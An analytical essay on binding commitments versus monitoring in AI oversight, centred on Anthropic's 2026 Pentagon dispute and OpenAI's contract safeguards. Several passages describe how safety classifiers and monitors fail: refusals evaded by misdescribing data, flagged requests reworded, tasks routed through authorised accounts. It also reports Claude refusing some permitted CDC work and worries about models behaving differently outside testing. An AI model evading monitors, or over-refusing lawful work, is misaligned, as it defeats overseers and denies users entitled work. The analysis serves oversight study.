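# Binding commitments and monitoring as two sources of assurance in AI oversight

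## Two ways to rely on another party

Binding commitments and monitoring are two sources of assurance, or confidence about how another party will behave. A commitment gives assurance because the other party has bound itself, by contract, law, treaty or public pledge, and stands to lose something by going back on it. Monitoring gives assurance because somebody can check what the other party does. Lenders, regulators and arms control negotiators have long had to choose between the two or combine them. The same choice now comes up in the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) when an AI company sells a model to a military, when people hand work to an AI system, when the public relies on an AI company's account of its own safety practices, and when states consider jointly limiting AI development.

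A parent who lends a car to a newly licensed teenager has this choice. The parent can ask for a promise, using a form that both sides sign, such as the Georgia Department of Driver Services' *Parent-Teen Driving Agreement*. The teenager agrees to check in before every drive, obey traffic laws and take no unnecessary risks, and the form has a blank beside each example violation for the number of weeks or months without driving privileges. Or the parent can rely on equipment. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Parents use Ford system to place limits on teen drivers* (2018) reports that some cars now come with systems that let parents monitor the driving. Ford's version, MyKey, also lets the owner program the teenager's key so that the car will not exceed a set speed.

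The parent here is the relying party, who needs assurance about someone else's conduct, and the teenager is the counterparty, whose conduct is in question. In AI, the counterparty may be a customer, a company, a state or an AI system. Commitment-based assurance is confidence based on what the counterparty has bound itself to do, while visibility-based assurance is confidence based on what the relying party can see for itself and, where it keeps the means, stop. An AI system doesn't sign contracts, so its closest equivalent to a commitment is the values its developers trained into it.

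Economists have used a similar division for decades. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) studied principals who delegate decisions to agents, as shareholders do to managers. The principal spends money on monitoring. The agent may spend money on what they called bonding, which means guaranteeing that it will not take certain harmful actions or that the principal will be compensated if it does. Bonding can benefit the agent, and they set out to explain why firms would themselves propose the restrictions that lenders place on them. They also expected that in most relationships, even after both kinds of spending, the agent's decisions would still differ from those that would serve the principal best. They called the cost of this difference the "residual loss".

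### Seeing and stopping

Jensen and Meckling's "monitoring" included budget restrictions and operating rules as well as observation. This broad definition is convenient for adding up costs, but it hides a difference that matters a great deal in AI. Monitoring, in the narrower sense, is collecting evidence of what the counterparty does, during or after the act. Operational control is the power to block, change or end the activity while it is under way. For example, a report on last week's driving is monitoring, while a speed cap is operational control and works even if the parent never reads a report.

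Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, make a related distinction between control and oversight, after finding that regulators and researchers often use the two words interchangeably. They define control as operational, occurring before or during the act, and oversight as either occurring after the act or being part of management and governance. Oversight works by detecting failures, repairing them and giving people reasons to avoid future ones. Some oversight does prevent harm, but only through control. In their example, anomaly detection software alerts a person to something odd, and the person can prevent harm only if they have a way to intervene.

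Whether a check counts as oversight or control can depend on how the system is described. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory where a human inspector rejects faulty products. The inspector can be seen as overseeing an automated process, or as a control within a single system. For a customer, the practical question is whether faulty products leave the factory.

Whether a safeguard counts as control also depends on who is relying on it. Manheim and Homewood classify training a model to refuse certain requests as a form of control, because it acts before any output appears. That is right for the developer, but someone who only uses the model cannot inspect or adjust the training, so for them it works more like a promise.

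An AI company that runs a model on its own servers can have both powers. It can log what customers do, and it can run a classifier (a model that labels inputs or outputs, for example as allowed or forbidden) and withhold whatever the classifier flags. The company mostly loses both powers once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Manheim and Homewood note that developers of such open-weight chatbots generally have no oversight of what others do with them, and that users can remove the built-in controls by training the models further.

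Control also has a weakness, because somebody must define the limits in advance or judge each case on the spot. For example, a limit of 70 miles per hour doesn't prevent someone from driving past a school at 50.

### What makes a commitment binding

Some promises are more reliable than others. *The Concept of Legalization* (2003), a widely used account of international rules, classifies them by obligation, precision, and delegation. Under its definitions, obligation means that rules or commitments legally bind a state, precision means that the rules define the required conduct unambiguously, and delegation means that third parties have some authority over them. For commitments in general, four features seem to matter most for reliability: clear terms, a penalty, someone able to impose the penalty, and difficulty of revision.

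Clear terms define what counts as a breach. A teenager can easily dispute what "Take no unnecessary risks" covers. The Georgia form leaves less to dispute by naming cases, such as talking on a phone or driving when overly tired or angry. The form also shows that a document can appear to include a penalty when it doesn't, because the number of weeks without driving is blank until the family fills it in.

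The third feature is easy to overlook in a household, because the parent holds the keys. It is harder to provide when the relying party is weaker than the counterparty, or when both are states and no court can compel either. A company that breaks its own voluntary pledge may be the only body with authority to punish itself.

As for revision, a party's interests can change between the day it makes a promise and the day the promise falls due, and a promise that the party can withdraw on its own will tend to disappear when that happens. Game theorists therefore set a strict requirement. Collins's *Strategic moves and commitment* states that commitments must be observable and irreversible to be effective, and illustrates this with the game of chicken. Two drivers head straight at each other, and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who removes the steering wheel has committed to going straight,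 and the other driver, seeing this, does better to swerve. If the other driver doesn't see it, removing the wheel only makes a crash more likely. So even a pure commitment needs a little visibility, because the relying party has to know that it exists and still stands.

Few real commitments are irreversible. Parties amend contracts and legislatures repeal laws, so the practical questions are who must agree to a change and how much notice the relying party gets. Revision is not always a bad sign, since the Georgia form sets review dates at which the teenager can earn later hours and permission to carry more passengers.

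### What makes monitoring useful

Monitoring also gives little assurance unless the monitor has access to evidence, can interpret it and can respond in time. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a person who signs off on an AI system's actions needs evidence worth reading, enough time to study it, the authority to intervene and some way to change the result. Otherwise, the approval is mostly a formality. Arms control has a similar list. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) describes a 1989 United States government assessment for START, the treaty that limited American and Soviet strategic nuclear arms. The assessment distinguished between collecting information, evaluating the strategic significance of any cheating, and having countermeasures ready in time.

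Access can vary between rules in the same agreement. A parent learns of a speeding ticket or a late return with almost no effort, but usually doesn't learn of texting at the wheel, which is on the same Georgia form and carries the same kind of penalty. Parents may also fail to use the access they have. In IIHS's survey of 1,500 adults with a teenager and a MyKey-equipped Ford, 39 percent did not know they had the system.

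Monitoring data also has to be interpreted. A sensor's record of hard braking does not show whether the driver was reckless or was carefully avoiding a dog, or whether the teenager or a friend was driving. Manheim and Homewood note that a person can watch a language model change the code of a complex program, with every line in view, and still not know what the changes will do, because often the program's own developers do not fully understand it. Verification is stricter than monitoring. It means checking a specific claim of compliance against evidence that the counterparty cannot easily falsify.

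How quickly the evidence must arrive depends on the harm. Banks catch some fraud only after the event but early enough to reverse the transaction, which Manheim and Homewood consider acceptable. A crash, however, can't be reversed, so the evidence has to arrive before it happens. *Timely inspection and deterrence*, a game-theoretic study of inspections, defines the critical time as the longest inspectors can take to detect illegal activity if the agreement is to meet its objectives.

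Someone then has to act on the evidence. In *In-Vehicle Feedback With or Without Parent Communication Training and Teenage Driving Behaviors*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters who receives it. They ran a randomized trial in Ohio with 240 teenagers who had each received a traffic citation, and put a recording device in every car. One group of 80 got no feedback from the device. In another, the teenager got live alerts and a report every two weeks. In the third, the parents could read the reports too, and a specialist trained them to talk with their child about driving. When only the teenager got feedback, the rate of risky events, such as hard braking and speeding, was about the same as with no feedback (an adjusted ratio of 0.98). With the parents involved, the rate was about a third lower (0.68).

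Feedback alone still produced a 36 percent drop in the share of miles that teenagers drove while speeding. Parents in the last group received both the reports and the training, so the trial cannot separate the effect of seeing the reports from the effect of talking better. But all three groups had the same sensors, so collecting the data cannot explain the difference between them.

Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation as a rough measure of supervision where nothing better exists. If a system covers 90 percent of trips, detects 80 percent of the violations on them and leads to a correction in half of the detected cases, it deals with only 36 percent of violations.

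### When a breach stops paying

The deterrence condition combines detection and penalty in one inequality. Suppose a breach is detected with probability *p*. Compared with keeping the agreement, the counterparty gains *g* if the breach goes undetected and loses *L* if it is detected.

Where detection also blocks the gain, the counterparty gets *g* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *L* with probability *p*. Its expected return is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*, and the breach is unprofitable (at best it breaks even) when

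*p* ≥ *g*/(*g* + *L*).

Where detection comes too late to block anything, the counterparty keeps *g* either way and pays *L* on top if someone finds out. The expected return is *g* − *pL*, so the condition becomes

*p* ≥ *g*/*L*.

If *g* = 10 and *L* = 40, the relying party needs a detection probability of 10/50, or 0.20, with blocking and 10/40, or 0.25, without it. If the penalty *L* rises to 90 and blocking stays in place, a probability of 0.10 is enough.

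The operational control needed to stop a breach is worth most when the penalty is low, because the small gap between 0.20 and 0.25 widens as the penalty shrinks. At *L* = 5, the blocking version requires a probability of about 0.67, while the late version would require a probability of 2, which is impossible.

If breaches are never detected (*p* = 0), the expected return is *g*, so no penalty deters, however large. If there is no penalty (*L* = 0), monitoring after the fact never deters, even if it catches every breach, because the counterparty keeps the gain and loses nothing. Blocking with *L* = 0 is a little better because it removes the profit if detection is certain. If detection is less than certain, the counterparty can still profit from an attempt and loses nothing if caught.

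The late-detection formula goes back to the economics of crime. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, modelled an offender who keeps the proceeds but has a punishment deducted from them if convicted. If the offender cares only about the average outcome, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the punishment leaves the incentive to offend unchanged and saves money on police. This favours light monitoring with severe penalties, but Becker qualified that conclusion. Offenders who like risk respond more to the probability of conviction than to the punishment, and the estimates he cited for seven serious crimes in the United States suggested the same pattern. The formula also treats *p* as fixed. Spengler describes a result of Tsebelis's showing that once the inspector's own incentive to inspect is taken into account, a higher penalty need not reduce offences at all.

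The right *p* is the chance of detection on the route where detection is least likely, because a counterparty that wants to cheat will pick that route. A monitoring regime is therefore roughly as good as its weakest part, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues. With *g* = 10 and *L* = 40, a regime that catches 90 percent of breaches on two routes and 10 percent on a third fails the test, because *p* is 0.10.

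Deterring a breach is also a lower standard than being safe from one. Gan models two countries that agree to pause the development of advanced AI, using purely illustrative payoffs. A country gets 2.5 for complying, 3.2 for a secret advance that nobody answers, and 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and restarts its own program. So *g* is 0.7 and *L* is 1.5, and the blocking formula gives 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. That is enough to make cheating a worse choice than complying, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. A relying party would want a much higher *p* than the inequality requires if it could not survive a successful breach, or if its counterparty might breach by accident, since the inequality only describes a party that weighs the odds.

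### Four questions for any arrangement

The counterparty's promise determines what counts as a breach. What the relying party could see determines *p*, and what it could stop determines which version of the inequality applies. What followed a breach is the best available evidence about *L*, because deterrence depends on the loss the counterparty expects, and a penalty that nobody has ever imposed may deter little.

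A family with a signed Georgia form and a speed-capped key relies on different things for different rules. The key prevents speeds above the cap, so the promise hardly matters there. If the teenager comes home 45 minutes late, the parents will notice, but too late to stop it. The teenager can then expect the penalty the parents wrote in the blank, provided they enforced it last time. For texting at the wheel, the parents rely almost entirely on the promise.

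## Anthropic's contract limits on military use of Claude

Anthropic similarly relied on a promise when it supplied its Claude AI models to the United States military. Its terms banned two uses, but it had no way to monitor for either. In early 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, insisted that Anthropic drop both bans. Anthropic refused, and the Department labelled it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier whose products could endanger national security systems. The lawsuits that followed produced an unusually detailed record of what an AI company can see and stop once a military customer has its model.

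### Two bans on a network Anthropic could not see

Much of that detail comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on August 27. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a version for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks.

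The Department seemed comfortable with the arrangement. While both bans were in force, it vetted Anthropic for 18 months, granted it a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

One ban covered lethal autonomous warfare. By fully autonomous weapons, Amodei meant ones that choose and attack targets with no human involved. He thought they might prove critical to national defence, but considered current AI systems too unreliable to power them. He said the Department had not accepted an offer of joint research to improve those systems.

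The other ban covered mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei's complaint was partly about current law, which he wrote lets the government buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He wrote that AI can assemble those scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. A customer's promise to obey the law would not have been enough for Anthropic, because some of what it wanted to prevent was legal.

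The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection. Besides setting a usage policy like this one, Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways and runs safeguards that can detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's safeguards are much more limited. According to Judge Lin, a monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't affect what the model does.

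Judge Lin called the policy for military users a "purely contractual limit". Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that its role ends once it hands the model to the Department or a prime contractor. After that, it can't view prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" the model. To change a deployed model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Department and outside cloud providers test before anyone may use it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in the parallel case in Washington that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'".

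Anthropic therefore had a fairly clear promise from the Department, but almost no way to see whether the Department kept it and no power to interrupt a breach. If Anthropic had discovered a breach, it could have complained, gone to court or declined to supply the next version, but the copy already on the classified network would have kept working. Detection was so unlikely that, under the deterrence condition, any penalty would have had little force, so the bans depended on the Department's good faith.

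That may be worth more in a large organisation than in a single person, since many officials would have to go along with a breach and some might object. Judge Lin's order describes no breach of either ban. But Anthropic would have had no reliable way to detect one, so the absence of known breaches is weak evidence that the promise was working.

### The question about the Venezuela operation

On January 3, 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic put into the court record media reports that the company had raised concerns with Palantir, a military software contractor, about its technology's role in the operation.

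Accounts of this conversation differ, and it is still unclear what the executive asked. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, wrote that Anthropic's leadership had questioned a use that its terms clearly permitted. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Judge Lin noted that the record doesn't show whether the unnamed executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the task, about legality or morality, or about something else. Michael identified nothing Anthropic did to stop the use, and Amodei told the Department before the designation that the company had no objection to the use.

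Judge Lin's order also doesn't explain how the executive knew that Claude was involved. Anthropic had no access to the Department's prompts, so the executive must have learned it from someone at the contractor, someone in government, or a journalist. A company with no monitoring of its own can still learn how its product is used through partners, leaks, news coverage and the customer's own remarks.

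These routes work best for the most conspicuous uses. The capture of a president makes headlines, and reporters then ask what tools the military used. If an agency used Claude to assemble profiles of millions of Americans, there might be no event for anyone to report, and the few people who knew could face prosecution for disclosing classified work. So the surveillance ban was probably the harder of Anthropic's two bans to check by hearsay. Rumours also arrive late and usually lack the details needed to tell a breach from a permitted use, so the company can do little more than ask about them.

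In the memorandum that justified the designation, Michael listed the question about the operation last among the developments that had raised Anthropic's risk level, and wrote that it "further compounded" the company's hostile posture. Asking a business partner is about the mildest form of monitoring available to a company that can't see how its product is used, yet this customer counted the question as evidence of a threat.

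### Refusal and blacklisting

The dispute over the contract began in the fall of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department platform, and the Department asked Anthropic to replace all its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two bans. On January 9, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth instructed the Department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract through which it buys AI services.

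Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to the undisputed account in Judge Lin's order, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it considers essential.

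Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He pointed out that the two threats were contradictory, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that Claude was indispensable. He accepted that the Department could choose another supplier and promised a smooth transition if it did.

On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He made the designation formal on March 3, under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said he thought they were "very close". By then OpenAI had announced its own Pentagon deal, with different safeguards.

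Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. On March 26 Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction suspending the President's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation before her. The injunction didn't require the Department to use Claude or stop the Department from lawfully moving to another provider. On April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington, which handles challenges under the other law, declined to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict.

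### The vendor as a threat

In a four-page memorandum of March 2, Michael described a vendor that could disable its model, or change how it behaved, "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the vendor felt that the customer had crossed one of its red lines. The Department, Michael wrote, would then be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

The government's argument changed as evidence about Anthropic's access to Claude undercut it. In a declaration of March 17, Michael still said that Anthropic might shut off Claude during an operation, a worry that would have been hard to dismiss if Anthropic had been able to do so. A week later he wrote only about the risk in model updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were saying that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern" and that the danger was a future version that Anthropic had quietly altered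 to reflect its own moral and policy judgments.

This second argument is better than the first, and the appeals court's majority accepted a version of it. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority answered the point about the kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training in each new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A model that nobody can alter is safe from interference but soon goes out of date, and when the Department replaces it, the new version brings whatever the company has trained into it. A vendor with no control over the running system can therefore still influence the customer's operations a year later.

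The Department could cite some past refusals. The majority observed that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). In 2025, for example, the commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Judge Lin found no sign of malice, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem once it found out. Still, a refusal that only delays work in an office can get soldiers killed in a military operation, whatever the vendor's motives. The majority wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

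The negotiations gave the Department another reason to worry. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic could see this as flexibility, since the alternative was a ban with no exceptions, but a commander who needed an exception would have to wait for a private company to respond before an operation could proceed. Thayer (2026), who supported the Department in the appeals case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty that arises when the vendor of a mission-critical system reserves control over lawful military uses.

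Anthropic first points to the tests that the Department and its cloud providers run on each new model before approving it, which include prompts that imitate the intended uses. The Department also decides when to deploy the model. Judge Lin found that the government had offered no evidence that this testing would miss a vulnerability that Anthropic had introduced. That doesn't quite prove the testing would catch one, since testers can try only the situations they think of, and a model could behave well in all of those and badly in another. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the appeals court's hearing in May.

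The black-box argument applies to every AI vendor, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other opaque model. The case against Anthropic in particular therefore depended on trust. The Department could argue that Anthropic had in effect declared its loyalties when it wrote that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". A supplier with strong convictions about how the military should use its product has more reason to tamper with it than a supplier with none.

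Anthropic stated its limits openly, argued about them for months, and offered to leave, whereas a saboteur would be better off signing the contract and saying nothing. Signing an "all lawful uses" clause also would not have removed Anthropic's ability to retrain the model. Judge Lin took this point from the government's own filings, which said the Department feared secret alterations "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If so, Anthropic could not have ended the risk by agreeing to the clause. Each side would still have relied on a promise from the other, because the Department could only partly check future versions of the model and Anthropic couldn't check future uses at all.

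The two sides' needs also conflict directly. Anthropic could have made its bans far more reliable with live access to prompts and the ability to turn the model off. But Michael warned about those powers in his memorandum, and a military would have good reason to refuse them to any supplier. Anthropic had settled for contract terms, the least intrusive limit a vendor can ask for, and the Department called even that an "operational veto".

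### Two laws and two rulings

Judge Lin's August ruling set aside the designation before her, which Hegseth had made under a 2010 procurement law. That law is aimed at an "adversary" who might sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, or otherwise undermine it. She read this as covering covert acts and hacks, not a position taken openly in a contract negotiation. She also found that the Department had not seriously considered milder measures, such as ending its purchases, and that the government had denied Anthropic notice and a chance to respond.

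Judge Lin's main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael had complained in his memorandum of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth had accused the company of arrogance in his announcement. The Department had documented no supply chain concern during two years of work under the same restrictions. Judge Lin also blocked the President's ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors, which the government conceded had no basis in statute.

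The D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a majority of two, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. This designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which has broader wording. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority read the Act to cover the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority was willing to assume that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

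The rulings can stand together because the two laws differ, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower one. Their factual findings are harder to reconcile. The majority found that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term that it considered essential, not for its views on AI regulation. The timing fits either account, since Amodei's refusal and his public criticism came in the same statement, the day before the blacklisting. But Judge Lin also had other evidence. Officials had repeatedly referred to Anthropic's attitude and publicity, and Michael was still trying to close a deal after the designation, which would be odd if he believed the company was a likely saboteur.

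The majority also excused the Department from looking for narrower remedies. It accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" and avoid the delay and expense of examining every possible use of Claude by each of the Department's prime contractors. The Department, too, did not have a full view of how Claude was used, and it chose to exclude Anthropic rather than find out where its contractors used Claude and how much depended on it.

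Judge Henderson would have read "manipulate" to require intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, because the statute lists it alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, Congress did not mean to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

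That warning applies beyond this case. Anthropic told Judge Lin that the measures before her, if they took full effect, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. No one had shown a breach of either ban, and the heavy penalty fell on Anthropic, the party that had asked for the commitment. Other vendors that want limits on military use now have to weigh the chance that asking for them will lose them the customer and many of its contractors. The majority answered that the President and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance the risks of a new technology. There is a real democratic argument for this, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. That argument is weaker for domestic surveillance, where the public may never learn what the government has decided.

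Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for basing key parts of its ruling on a dictionary when Congress's own words indicate a different kind of threat. The request was still pending on November 20, and the Department's exclusion of Claude stands until the judges act. Writing that day, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

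## The safeguards in OpenAI's and Google's Pentagon contracts

On February 27, hours after Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the Department's classified networks. OpenAI said it had kept both of Anthropic's limits and added a third. It also claimed that, unlike Anthropic, it had the technical means to check that the Department respected them. OpenAI published the main account of the terms, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), on February 28 and added to it on March 2. Google reached an agreement in April and, according to press reports, kept much less control.

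### What OpenAI and the Department agreed

OpenAI described three red lines under which it would not let the Department use its models for mass surveillance within the United States, to control autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes decisions automatically, as a "social credit" system does. The contract clauses it published are narrower because they tie each red line to rules the Department already had to follow. The Department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", the standard Anthropic had refused. It may not use the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control, or to make high-stakes decisions where the same rules require human approval. The surveillance clause forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with" a list of existing authorities.

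As a technical safeguard, OpenAI runs its models in the cloud and does not install them on "edge devices", which are hardware in the field such as a drone's computer. It keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, which includes safeguards such as refusal training, classifiers and usage monitoring, and says it will not supply a version with the guardrails off. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".

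OpenAI wrote that it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms, though it did not expect to need to. It also said that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons law and policy "as they exist today", so loosening them later would not widen what the Department may do with the models.

The March 2 amendment followed protests from users and employees. It bars the Department from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and records the Department's understanding that the ban covers "deliberate" tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including through commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI said the Department had also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service without a new agreement.

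Parts of OpenAI's Pentagon contract were unfinished when the company announced it. On March 3, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on the new language but not formally signed it. A day later Connie LaRossa, OpenAI's head of US national security policy, said the terms of the safeguards were "still being negotiated", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. The two sides had set aside three months to settle open questions, including the technical safety mechanisms. Yet OpenAI had already said publicly that it was "confident" its models could not power autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

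### Who decides what is lawful

In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government procurement, distinguishes how much OpenAI's Pentagon contract forbids from who can enforce it. The published wording gives OpenAI no free-standing right to prohibit otherwise lawful uses. However, the contract does give OpenAI a way to enforce existing legal limits. The company generally could not sue over other people's rights under the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, but it could treat an unlawful search as a breach of its own agreement.

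At the time of use, the government will usually be the one deciding whether a search is unlawful. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) points out that a dispute might take months or years to resolve. This matters most for surveillance, where the government's reading of ordinary words can be surprising. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) explains that the government has long used "surveillance" to mean collecting data, not searching data it already holds. An agency could therefore ask a model to profile Americans from a database it bought last year and maintain that no surveillance had taken place. The amendment's reference to the "use" of commercial data suggests that this would count as surveillance, but the amendment lists such use as one means of "tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", and OpenAI has not published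 definitions of those terms.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" create another gap. EFF, a digital rights group, calls such qualifiers "weasel words". Laperruque gives the example of the U.S. Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If one percent of those users were Americans, the military acquired sensitive records on nearly a million Americans, arguably without deliberately tracking any of them.

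OpenAI replied that the Department considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. But OpenAI and the Department may not have meant the same thing by "illegal". Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, was asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyse commercially available data at scale, and she answered that the Pentagon had no legal authority to do so. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) contrasts her answer with a declassified 2022 intelligence report that describes the Department's collection of such data. If OpenAI thought the practice was already unlawful, it may have accepted "all lawful purposes" believing the phrase excluded something the Department considered permitted.

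The claim that the contract freezes the law as it stood at signing is also uncertain. Tillipman found limited support for it in the published text. The text gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, January 25, 2023, which suggests that the parties meant that version, but it cites the surveillance laws only by name. Mulligan said that OpenAI intended the law as it stood at signing, but *All Lawful Use*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, objects that contracts don't usually work that way. The Department can change many of its own policies without Congress, so if the contract doesn't freeze them, the Department could loosen a limit on itself and still comply with the contract.

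Mulligan told another questioner that she did not agree she was "obligated to share contract language". Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department national security lawyer, told The Intercept that only releasing the contract would settle the matter.

### A request to summarise records

OpenAI makes the stronger claim that its architecture lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. Suppose a military analyst gives the model travel records, phone contacts and purchases for six named people, and asks for a one-page summary of each person's movements and associates. The six might be suspected foreign agents whom the analyst has lawful authority to investigate, or they might be Americans who organised a protest and whose records came from a data broker. The analyst doesn't need to explain the purpose to get a good summary, so the two requests can be identical apart from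 the names.

A classifier in OpenAI's safety stack can read the request, the attached records and the model's answer. The classifier can also compare requests over time if OpenAI keeps suitable logs. It would probably catch an analyst who wrote that the aim was to monitor protesters. It could also flag American addresses and phone numbers, or an account used to request ten thousand profiles in a week.

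None of this gives the classifier information about why the analyst wants the summary, what legal authority covers it, how the government got the records or what happens to the answer. Amodei made the same argument in a memo to Anthropic's staff. The Decoder quotes him as writing that a model has no information on whether its data comes from Americans, or whether customers gave it with consent or somebody bought it "in sketchier ways". He added that users can often get past a refusal just by misdescribing the data. He judged such safeguards in military settings to be "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". Amodei was writing as a competitor, within hours of OpenAI's deal, and Fortune (2026) reported that he later apologised for the memo. His percentages are a guess, but his point about missing information doesn't depend on them.

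American addresses also don't establish whether a use is prohibited. Lawful foreign intelligence work often involves some information about Americans, and the amended clause prohibits only intentional surveillance of them. Even a classifier that identified every American correctly could not reliably determine the purpose of the work.

If lawful and prohibited requests read alike, a classifier that works from the text will flag the same share of each, so to stop 90 percent of the prohibited ones it must also stop 90 percent of the lawful ones. With the gain of 10 and penalty of 40 used earlier, blocking a fifth of prohibited requests would be enough to make a breach unprofitable, but the Department would also lose a fifth of its lawful summaries. This calculation assumes that a flag would bring the full penalty. When most flagged requests are lawful, a flag would be weak evidence of a breach,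 and OpenAI could hardly terminate the contract over one. The penalty then drops to almost nothing, and an analyst whose request fails can reword it and try again. A better classifier would not help, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to tell the requests apart.

Mass surveillance is also hard to recognise from individual requests, because it might consist of six summaries from each of fifty thousand analysts. OpenAI would need to link requests across units and know on whose behalf each unit was working. Laperruque asks what would stop an intelligence agency, which the amendment excludes, from having another part of the Department run its tasks. The request would then come from an authorised account.

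Cleared staff could supply some of the information the classifier lacks. An engineer who works alongside a unit can learn its mission and which databases feed the model. A cleared researcher could sample flagged requests and ask to see the authorisation for each. For the six names, one look at the case file might be enough.

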